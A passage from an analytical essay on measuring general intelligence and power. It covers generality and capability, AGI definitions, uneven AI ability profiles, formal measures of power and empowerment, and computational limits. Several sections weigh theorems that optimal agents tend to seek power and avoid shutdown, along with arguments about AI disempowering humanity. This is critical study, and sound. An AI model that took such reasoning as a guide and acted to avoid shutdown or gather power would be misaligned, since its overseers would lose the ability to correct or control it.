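All three have a capability of 5. To tell them apart, one also has to know how difficult the locks they open are. The quantity M weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when all the successes are at the easy end, where it equals Ψ²/2. The spread S measures how far an agent departs from this, and generality is the reciprocal of spread:

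S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1/S

For Ben, M is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, so his spread is √(50 − 25) = 5.

| | Opens | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | everything up to grade 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Ben | half at every grade | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Cleo | only locks above grade 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalized generality, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare tests with different scales. Ana's normalized generality is 1, Ben's is 0 and Cleo's is −1.

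An apprentice who opens every lock up to grade 1 and none above it has a capability of only 1, but his spread is 0, so he is exactly as general as Ana. A master who opened every lock in the world would be far more capable, but her spread would also be 0, so she would be no more general than the apprentice. So on this measure, generality doesn't require omnipotence.

The measure also reveals Ben's weakness to an examiner who never thought to separate keyed locks from combination locks. As long as the test includes some combination locks, the examiner would still notice that Ben fails half of the easy locks.

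Fully general agents are also easier to predict. If Ana opens a lock, she can open every easier one, and any more capable, fully general locksmith can open everything she can. We can't draw these conclusions about Cleo from seeing her open a vault.

Limited resources can favor generality. Suppose learning to open a kind of lock takes effort in proportion to its grade. M is then the total effort behind a locksmith's skills, and Cleo has put in three times as much effort as Ana to learn to open the same number of locks. The comparison assumes that every lock counts the same. If vaults pay a hundred times as much as padlocks, Cleo has chosen well. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a finite supply of energy favors specialists, but in this example scarcity alone favors whoever learns the easy tasks of every kind first, and specialists need some further advantage, such as better pay.

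### Mazes and letter series

Capability and generality can vary independently in theory, but they might still be correlated in real agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested this on 496 people with 23 mazes. In each maze, the player traces a route through a lattice and tries to collect as many yellow dots as possible. The researchers graded the mazes by structural features such as size and the number of steps.

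The correlation between capability and normalized generality was only 0.03, so people who could solve harder mazes performed about as evenly as others. Average normalized generality was 0.31, and about 13 percent of participants scored below 0, which means they tended to fail more on the easier mazes. Some of them may have followed a strategy that works only for certain mazes, such as staying near the middle.

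The result also bears on Spearman's hypothesis that the g factor is weaker among more able people. If this held for individual generality, more capable people would have been less general, but they weren't.

The other test was to complete series of letters, such as a, c, e, g. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had results from 48 people and added results from 12 programs. They graded the difficulty of each series by a variant of Kolmogorov complexity called Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If two rules are equally long, the series whose rule takes longer to compute therefore counts as harder.

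Among the 48 people, the correlation was 0.36, so the more capable ones tended to be more general. With the programs included, it was 0.32. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions, in which each letter comes a fixed number of places after the last, did very well on capability. But they were less general than most of the people, because they failed simple series that followed other patterns.

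These studies are good evidence that capability and generality can differ in real agents, but weaker evidence about how they are related. With 48 people, a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, and 23 mazes per person give a noisy estimate of anyone's generality. Each study also used a single kind of puzzle, so someone who solves every easy maze may still be bad at letter series or at everyday tasks such as cooking.

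### Who grades the tasks

The weak point of the account is that its results depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which 419 programs sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals, and the same answers are scored on different scales of difficulty. On one scale, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. On another, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many tests to classify it. The correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 on the first scale and 0.11 on the second. The most capable program was a neural network on one scale and a much simpler linear method on the other.

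The locksmiths show how this can happen even when everyone agrees which locks are harder. Suppose a new examiner keeps the order of the locks but thinks the hard ones are further apart in difficulty. She replaces each grade h with h²/10, so grade 5 becomes 2.5 and grade 10 stays at 10. Ana's capability drops to 2.5, Ben's remains 5 and Cleo's rises to 7.5. Cleo's capability is now three times Ana's, although each locksmith can open only the same locks as before.

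Ana's spread is still 0 because she opens everything up to some grade. Whether an agent is fully general depends only on the order of the tasks. Its capability also depends on the spacing between them, as does its degree of generality if it isn't fully general.

The order of difficulty can also be disputed. The clerk needs a working day to multiply two 100-digit numbers, and a laptop needs almost no time. But people recognize faces at a glance, while programmers needed decades to get computers to do it. People and computers will each look erratic on a scale based on the other's effort.

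A low generality score may also mean only that the difficulty scale is wrong. In one experiment, ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 they had already met. If the number of smells to remember determined the difficulty, a rat should do well up to some number and then fail. But most of the rats did about equally well however many smells there were, so they got low generality scores. Perhaps rats have uneven memories, but it seems more likely that the number of smells isn't what makes the task hard.

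Levin's Kt comes closest to a neutral scale because it doesn't depend on who takes the test. But it uses program lengths, which depend on the choice of reference machine, a problem it shares with universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say only that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible.

A more practical way to test a scale is to use it to predict results that nobody used to build it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wrote 18 scales, with levels from 0 to 5 and above, for the demands that test questions make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people.

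They then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. Given one question that a language model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor assigned the right one a higher chance of success about 84 percent of the time, on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was still 81 percent for tasks that were not in the predictor's training data and 75 percent for entirely new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

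So a difficulty scale can reflect more than an examiner's opinion, but this success took 18 scales. An agent whose ability differs across those scales may have no single level of difficulty up to which it can do everything. Someone still has to decide how to combine the scales to call one agent more general than another.

### Practice and expert time as yardsticks

Two other accounts also tie general intelligence to limited resources, but to different ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet considers what a system needed to become skilled. He argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can give a system any level of skill at a task, so skill alone reveals little about the system. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program's skill may come from the intelligence of its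 programmers.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His definition takes into account how much the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If Ana needed 50 practice locks to reach grade 5 and a colleague needed 5,000, they have the same success curve, but Ana is more intelligent by Chollet's standard. A robot with a master key could open every lock, but that ability would not make it intelligent by his standard because it did not have to learn anything to open them.

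Capability is a better guide than his measure to what a system can do today, but a worse guide to what it will do when its tasks change. One could combine the two by grading tasks by how hard they are to learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider this, but point out that learning tasks depend on each other. An animal can't learn to find food in a new place before it can recognize food, so the tasks would have to be arranged in a network of prerequisites instead of on a single scale.

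Chollet's account also has a measurement problem, which is how to count what a system already knows. If a language model learns a new game from a page of rules, it is a very slow learner if its earlier training on a vast amount of text counts as practice, but a very quick one if that training is treated as the counterpart of human evolution. People can reasonably disagree about which comparison is fair.

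The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the time of human experts instead. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he compares a system with experts who each get a fixed time t for a task. If the system does better than most of them on most cognitive tasks, he calls it a t-AGI. He gives these examples:

| Time t | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognizing objects, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
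| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | negotiating a business deal, developing a new app |
| 1 month | founding a startup, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | basically everything |

He thinks a year is enough because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts. For systems beyond the human level, he defines a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Even that system needn't be omnipotent, since it only has to outdo everyone on Earth working together for a year.

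Ngo's framework measures difficulty by expert time, and he expects longer tasks to be harder for AI for three reasons. Staying coherent over a long period is difficult even for people. As a task goes on, a model meets situations less and less like those in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

But a task can take a long time without being hard in any other way. Zhou and colleagues, in a 2025 preprint of their paper, give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are. It takes longer than a single addition but requires no more quantitative reasoning, so they put the time a person needs on a separate scale, called volume. Volume still affects success because slips add up over a long task, as they do in the clerk's long multiplications. Someone who hires a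 system for a month's work should therefore care about volume as much as Ngo does. But finding out what kind of reasoning the system lacks requires measuring volume separately from other kinds of difficulty.

Ngo's definition also allows large gaps. A system that beat the experts on 60 percent of hour-long tasks and couldn't do the other 40 percent at all would be a one-hour AGI. The definition limits the experts' time but not the machine's computation. Ngo leaves out a limit on computation because he expects that a system that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. That forecast may well be right, but it isn't part of the definition.

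### How evenly AI models perform

Several groups have recently measured how AI models perform across many abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. They took ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

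| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

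Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix the total, because an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean mostly prevents this by multiplying the scores together, so that a single zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati averages over a range of means from lenient to very strict, and GPT-5's score falls to 24 percent. To keep a single zero from deciding the result, he replaces it with a tiny positive number. Making that number a million times smaller would lower GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 percent to about 4. Fourati is right that an average hides gaps, but it seems better to list the gaps than to combine them into another single number.

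GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory also depends on what counts as part of the system. Reynolds says that many models use very long context windows or look things up in outside stores "to fake persistence". The clerk uses paper in the same way. If the operator supplies a store of notes as a resource, the gap is much smaller than a score of zero indicates.

Vision is another weak area. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 parts of a standard intelligence test. The models mostly scored around the 98th percentile of humans or higher on verbal comprehension and working memory. Five of the six scored below the 1st percentile on reasoning about pictures, and the best scored at the 10th.

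The human test was too easy for the models in some areas and too hard in others, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built one with a wider range of difficulty. They gave it to successive models, up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The new test includes puzzles about the weights of shapes on balanced scales. Some are described in words and others are drawn as pictures, but both use the same kind of mathematics. The models soon came close to mastering the verbal puzzles but improved much more slowly on the pictorial ones. They also improved slowly at spotting what was missing from an image.

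This is good evidence that the models' skill at such reasoning doesn't fully carry over from words to pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limit in the models' architecture, but say a shortage of visual training data could also explain it. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and the overall trend was steeply upward. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times those of the oldest model in the series.

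The two studies seem to contradict each other on working memory because they tested it differently. The intelligence test, on which older models reached the human ceiling, asked for things like repeating digits and doing arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10, also included memory for sounds, images and long videos. A model's profile can therefore look even or uneven depending on which tasks a study puts under each heading.

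The scales of Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this by rating individual questions. One fairly small model scored 90.5 percent on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3 percent on another. Its ability was between 4 and 5 on three scales for reasoning, which means it had an even chance of correctly answering questions of about that level. Typical questions on the first benchmark were at level 2 or lower, while many on the second were at 4 or 5, so one would expect both scores from a model with a limited ability to reason. However, the scales cover only text, and all 15 models tested date from early 2025 or before.

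In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to six AI systems. The systems differed more from one ability to another than from one model family to another, so switching to another developer's model probably wouldn't close most of the gaps. Prunty and colleagues give two examples of unevenness in current AI. Language models hold far more factual knowledge than any person, while systems that otherwise seem highly capable are still unreliable at perceiving and acting in visually complex surroundings.

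Prunty and colleagues compare ability to the high jump. We can predict that an athlete who clears every bar up to two meters will fail at three, but we learn little from an 85 percent success rate unless we also know how high the bars were. They argue that organizations can make better use of a weaker system with predictable failures than of a more accurate one that fails without warning. This is a practical reason to care about generality as well as capability.

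Current models are broad, but their abilities are very uneven. It is harder to say whether they are more uneven than people's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of people on ten faculties, and a system could score above the human median on all ten. By definition, at least half of all people would fall short of that, and probably far more, since few people are above average at everything.

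A profile can also miss smaller gaps, because averaging over a whole ability hides them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence next to "holes" of error. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, and a small change in wording or formatting can change the result.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes much of the unevenness to missing abilities that would let a system make up for its weaknesses, as a student can by working harder after a bad grade halfway through a course. In one of its examples, the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly failed to produce valid chess positions. It is an excellent programmer and had already loaded software that could have checked the positions, but it failed because it didn't use that skill or software and carried on with a strategy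 that wasn't working. A later model may well do better at this task.

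## Ability, opportunity and power

An agent can have every skill a task requires and still be unable to do it. Suppose a concert pianist spends a year on an island without a piano. She can still play in the sense that she would play well if someone brought her one, but in another sense she can't, because she has nothing to play on.

Philosophers say that she keeps the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability. Tony Honoré drew this distinction in 1964 and Alfred Mele in 2003, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which gives the example of a trained tennis player miles from any court. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) quotes Mele as writing that he is able to golf, but not just now, because he is in his office and "it is too small to house a golf course".

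J. L. Austin noticed that "can" sometimes refers only to an ability and sometimes only to an opportunity. A beginner at a piano has the opportunity to play a sonata but not the ability. In what Austin called the "all-in" sense of "can", a person who can do something has both.

The pianist's ability is called general because she has it wherever she is, even though it covers a single activity. Kittle points out that general abilities also differ in how many circumstances they can be used in. In his example, Marvin can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while he listens to one particular song, but Margot can do it to any music. Neither can do it in a silent room, but Margot will find an opportunity far more often.

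Identical agents can have different opportunities. Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if it depends only on the agent's internal makeup, and wide if it also depends on the surroundings. Two copies of the same computer program have the same narrow abilities. If only one copy has access to a bank account, only that copy has the wide ability to pay a bill.

### What "in principle" leaves out

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that language in actual situations. To study competence, he described an ideal speaker who never forgets, gets distracted or makes a slip. For example, "The loaf the baker the clerk paid baked was stale" follows the rules of English grammar, but most people run out of memory while parsing it. With a pencil, they can use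 the grammar they already know to work out that the clerk paid the baker, the baker baked the loaf and the loaf was stale.

The pianist's general ability leaves out only things outside her, such as the piano. It includes her actual memory and her tendency to make mistakes, which Chomsky's competence leaves out. Other claims about what an agent can do "in principle" leave out other things:

| Claim | Keeps | Leaves out |
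|---|---|---|
| The pianist can play. | her skill, memory and error rate | the piano and access to it |
| A speaker is competent in English. | knowledge of the grammar | limits of memory and attention, slips |
| A clerk with paper can compute anything computable. | the ability to follow simple rules | limits on time and paper, slips |
| A brain can learn anything computable (Hassabis). | the brain's way of learning | limits on time, memory and data |

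These simplifications helped Chomsky describe grammar and Turing define which numbers a person could calculate. But a claim about what an agent can do in principle does not predict what it will achieve in practice. Such a prediction has to account for everything the claim left out. An agent's practical power is the range of outcomes it can bring about from its actual position, given its resources and the opposition it faces.

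### A formula for the power of a position

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and give a formula for it. In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. Every state s has a reward R(s), and a full list of rewards represents a goal. A reward that comes t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. V*(s) is the total discounted reward that a perfect decision-maker can expect from state s onward. The power of a state is then

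POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, because it can no longer change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would typically grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a traveler is at a station with trains to three towns, and no trains ever leave those towns. How much she would like each town is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. She takes the train to her favorite, whose reward we can call M, and collects M at every step from then on:

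V*(s) − R(s) = γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M, so the power of the station is the average value of M. The chance that all of n random numbers are below x is xⁿ, so the average of the largest is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

The station's power is 3/4 with trains to three towns and 1/2 with a train to only one. The traveler is equally intelligent and makes the best choice in both cases, so the difference in power comes entirely from the trains.

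Even an all-powerful agent doesn't reach 1 on this scale. Turner and colleagues prove that the power of a state can't exceed the average reward of the best state in the world. An agent that could go to any of ten states in one step and stay there would have a power of 10/11, because even the best of the ten usually has a reward below 1.

The formula assumes perfect decisions, which sometimes gives odd results. For example, buying the winning ticket would win you the lottery, but you don't have the power to win the lottery at will. Mele similarly points out that someone who rolls a six with a die was able to roll it in a simple sense, but had no control over it.

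Turner and colleagues therefore also define power for agents with limited knowledge. In their example, an agent starts at a fork where both branches lead to permanent end states. The left branch leads to two of them, and either is easy to reach. The right branch leads to three, but two of these are behind single actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards like the traveler's, an agent's power at the fork depends on what it knows:

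| What the agent knows | End states it can choose from | Power |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it acts at random | none | 1/2 |
| everything except the two hidden actions | 3 | 3/4 |
| everything | 5 | 5/6 |

The agent gains as much power by learning about the three accessible end states as the traveler gains by moving from the small station to the large one. Knowledge also affects which position gives an agent more power. A perfect decision-maker has more power on the right branch (3/4 versus 2/3), but an agent that can't find the hidden actions has more on the left (2/3 versus 1/2).

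### Influence without goals

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, does not depend on an agent's goals. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to what it later senses. If each action always has the same effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. The station with three trains gives the traveler log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the station with one gives her 0. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, not what it does.

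Measuring empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and the choice can affect the result. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment never settles because it keeps changing as the number of steps alternates between odd and even.

A bigger problem is that empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone cares about them. Suppose a prisoner's cell has a panel of 1,000 colored lights that she can switch on or off in any pattern. She has 1,000 bits of empowerment, while the jailer, who decides only whether the door is open, has one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such gaps can be arbitrarily large. An AI assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment could therefore give her a lot of useless influence instead of controls that would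 let her reach every goal she might have.

An agent can also have influence and never get what it wants. If a four-floor elevator is rewired so that each button leads to a different wrong floor, the rider never arrives at the floor she wants, but she can still bring about four outcomes, so her empowerment is still two bits. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes this objective empowerment from subjective empowerment, the control an agent believes it has, which is also two bits if the rider trusts the labels.

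Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast empowerment with a measure based on the chance that a person would reach each goal on a list if she pursued it. The rider who trusts the labels has no chance of reaching any floor she chooses, so this measure detects the problem. In simulations of random environments, the measures they compared were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

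### Objections to POWER

POWER takes goals into account, but it can have the same problem as empowerment. If every pattern of lights counts as a separate state with its own random reward, the prisoner's POWER is almost 1 and the jailer's is 2/3.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses a similar example against a theorem of Turner and colleagues. They prove that in many environments, keeping options open is best for most goals. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is best for most goals. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there is best for most goals.

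One could accept this result, but then designers could make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it undermines the shutdown argument, which also relies on counting states. The reply seems right, and it means that someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter before the formula can usefully measure power.

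Another objection concerns the word "most". Power depends on which goals one averages over. If the only goal considered is to be shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues deal with this by taking any set of goals and reassigning the rewards among states in every possible way. They show that the state with more options is more powerful at least as often as it is less powerful. But as Thorstad points out, an agent acts on its own goals, not on rearranged versions of them. To predict its behavior, one needs to know which goals its designers and training are likely to produce. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many agents that don't make perfect decisions, but this doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

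Thorstad also argues that this concept of power is too weak to support fears that AI will disempower humanity. An agent gains power in this sense whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea.

Having more power isn't always useful, either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is better for two thirds of goals. For those goals, the more powerful state is a detour, just as the capital is a detour for someone who wants to visit the next village, even if far more trains leave from the capital.

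Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that some positions can't be ranked without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose the traveler gets two offers involving ten towns. The first guarantees her a choice between two particular towns. The second is a coin toss that lets her pick any of the ten on heads and sends her to a random one on tails.

| | Chance of a good town with the sure choice | Chance with the coin toss |
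|---|---|---|
| She likes only one town, equally likely to be any of the ten | 20% | 55% |
| She likes every town but one | 100% | 95% |

Which offer gives her more power depends on how picky she is. A guaranteed choice of any of the ten towns would be at least as good as either offer, whatever she wanted. This helps explain why Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

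These objections limit what POWER can predict, but the comparison between the two stations still holds if the large station also has a train to the town the small one serves. The large station is then at least as good for every goal, and the traveler is equally intelligent at both.

### From good plans to achieved goals

People who expect a generally intelligent agent to be able to do almost anything seem to reason as follows:

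1. The agent can find good plans for most goals.
2. It has, or can get, the resources those plans need.
3. Nothing blocks the plans.
4. So the agent can achieve most goals.

Competence establishes only the first premise. The traveler at the small station always finds the best plan, which is to take the only train, but her power is still just 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski but arguably still knows how to and can teach others. He can plan a perfect descent without being able to ski it.

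The phrase "good plans" is ambiguous, which can hide the gap. It could mean the best plans available, which a competent agent can always have even if it achieves very little. It could also mean plans that will succeed, but then the first premise already includes the resources and the lack of obstacles that the next two premises are supposed to add.

The third premise can't be true of everyone. If two brilliant bidders want the same painting, at most one will get it, and making both more intelligent doesn't change this. The formula for POWER treats other people as part of the fixed rules for how the world responds to the agent, so it doesn't show how a rival might change tactics. Empowerment has a similar limitation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the usual single-agent definition doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

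The word "most" also needs care, because the premises may be true of different goals. Suppose the agent has good plans for 60 percent of its goals, enough resources for 60 percent and a clear path for 60 percent. There may be no goal for which it has all three. If each figure is 90 percent, it has all three for at least 70 percent of its goals. Even then, the conclusion applies to each goal separately, and the agent may not be able to achieve them all together. For example, a pianist with one free evening may be able to play any one of a hundred concertos, but not all of them.

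The best reply is that getting resources and removing obstacles are goals too, so an agent that plans well for most goals will usually plan well for these. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) calls general intelligence a "meta-capability" because it helps an agent acquire other capabilities. Humans evolved on the African savannah, but they invented clothing, shelter and agriculture, which allowed them to live in deserts and tundra. Similarly, the pianist on the island might build a raft, sail to the mainland and rent a piano, so her access to a piano depends partly on her intelligence.

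This is a serious reply, but a plan for getting resources usually needs some starting resources. Suppose a pianist needs $5,000 for a piano and has $100, which she uses to buy and resell old instruments. If she gains 10 percent a month and reinvests everything, she can buy the piano after 42 months. A better planner who gains 20 percent a month needs only 22. But if she starts with nothing and nobody will lend to her, the rate of return makes no difference. And if she needs the piano for a recital next month, neither rate is fast enough.

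A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, explained in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), describes more exactly when an agent benefits from gathering resources. In the model, the world consists of regions, and the agent divides its resources among them. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and sometimes more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in that region and could use the gain to do better elsewhere, every best strategy extracts resources from the region. If it does care, the same result requires the benefit elsewhere to be greater than the most it could lose in the region.

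In their simplest example, each region contains bits that are 1, 0 or disordered. The agent gets a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a disordered bit, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, especially in the regions it values most. A perfect planner will use the 1s in a region it doesn't care about for energy to make 1s in a region it does. But each new 1 uses up an old one or a unit of energy the agent already had, so planning can improve where the 1s are but can't increase the total of 1s and stored energy. If the world contains only 0s and the agent has no energy, even a perfect planner can't change anything.

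The reply therefore holds if the agent has enough resources to start a plan that yields more than it uses, can keep reinvesting the gains, and can turn them into what its goal requires before the deadline. Physics or mathematics may make the last condition impossible to meet. How often real agents meet all three is an empirical question.

An agent that could gain resources might choose not to. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. That choice matters a great deal for predicting what an AI would do, but the conclusion of the four-step argument is only about what it could do.

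Opposition can also grow as the agent succeeds. For example, a landlord who ignores a tenant's keyboard may well object to three grand pianos. Other people can plan too, and if they start with far more resources, the agent may need to plan much better than they do just to keep up.

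## Limits that hold for every intelligence

Some obstacles can disappear, as when a rival gives up or a poor agent earns money, but others remain whatever the agent does. Heninger and Johnson look for these lasting obstacles by imagining a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics. Anything impossible for that mind is also impossible for every lesser one.

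### Searches that would outlast the universe

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, called its hash. A computer can calculate the hash in a fraction of a second, but if the hash function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash except by guessing. Websites use this to check passwords without storing them. They store each password's hash and compare it with the hash of whatever the visitor types.

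If the hash is 256 bits long, each guess has a chance of one in 2²⁵⁶ of matching it, so a search takes about 10⁷⁷ tries on average. A machine that made 10¹⁸ tries per second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A quantum computer could use a search method that needs only about 2¹²⁸ steps, but at the same speed it would still take some ten trillion years. (These figures are for a text that could be anything. If it is a common password, there are few candidates and guessing is quick.)

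The calculation assumes that there is no shortcut, which nobody has proved. Whether one exists is closely related to a famous open problem in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking a guess against a hash is quick, so if P equals NP, there is also a quick way to find a text that matches.

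A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is NP-hard. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips through 20 towns and about 7 × 10⁷⁹ through 60. The best methods don't check every trip, but no known method always finds the shortest one quickly.

Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. To prove it, they would have to rule out every quick method, including methods that don't search at all. A blog post, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), illustrates this with a made-up method for finding a group of mutual acquaintances in a network. The method calculates a list of numbers from the whole network and checks whether certain pairs are far enough apart. It doesn't work, but a proof would also have to exclude infinitely many others that may be just as strange.

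The June 2026 post predicted that neither people nor machines would settle the question in its author's lifetime. That prediction already looks less likely to hold. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about a related problem in November. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He was also "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography, though no AI had publicly broken a widely used form of encryption.

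Settling whether P = NP might change less in practice than people expect. If P = NP, the algorithms for NP-hard problems in NP could still be too slow to use, because even n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems must have some hard cases, but a typical hash could still be easy to invert.

### Why hard problems often have good solutions

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects nearly every step of an argument that NP-hardness prevents AI from ever being much more powerful than people. Some skeptics argue that most important tasks are NP-hard, so even the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than we do and will gain little from it.

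NP-hardness is about exact answers in the worst case, and people usually need less than that. Researchers have found the shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. On a trip of 1,000 kilometers, that difference would add less than 500 meters.

A hash is different because an almost correct answer is useless. Designers of hash functions make sure that changing one letter of the text changes the hash completely, so nobody can tell from the hash that a guess was close. They also try to make every case hard, not just the worst one. *Respect the P v NP Problem* describes the present situation as one in which AI can bring most of the benefits of P = NP while codes remain unbroken, and these design choices help explain how that is possible.

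Some practical problems are harder than planning a trip. A commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, accepts that worst cases can be misleading but argues that many problems are also hard in practice, and that theory gives reasons to expect this. The examples given are from chaotic systems.

An agent can also change the problem. A robot that is bad at finding its way around a warehouse can follow lines on the floor. Someone who wants a password can steal it instead of inverting its hash. Gwern lists many ways the US National Security Agency obtained secrets without any mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the mail and tapping the cables between data centers. The figure of 10⁵¹ years therefore applies only to inverting the hash. But if the hash is all that remains of a long random text, there is no copy to steal, and a superintelligence would be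 no more able to recover the text than anyone else.

The essay concludes that complexity classes reveal little about what agents can do, and that "at most, they demonstrate that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". That seems right for most everyday planning, but it understates the limit when someone has deliberately built a hard problem, as cryptographers do.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

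In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the rate of growth, a forecast remains useful for a time

T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / initial error)

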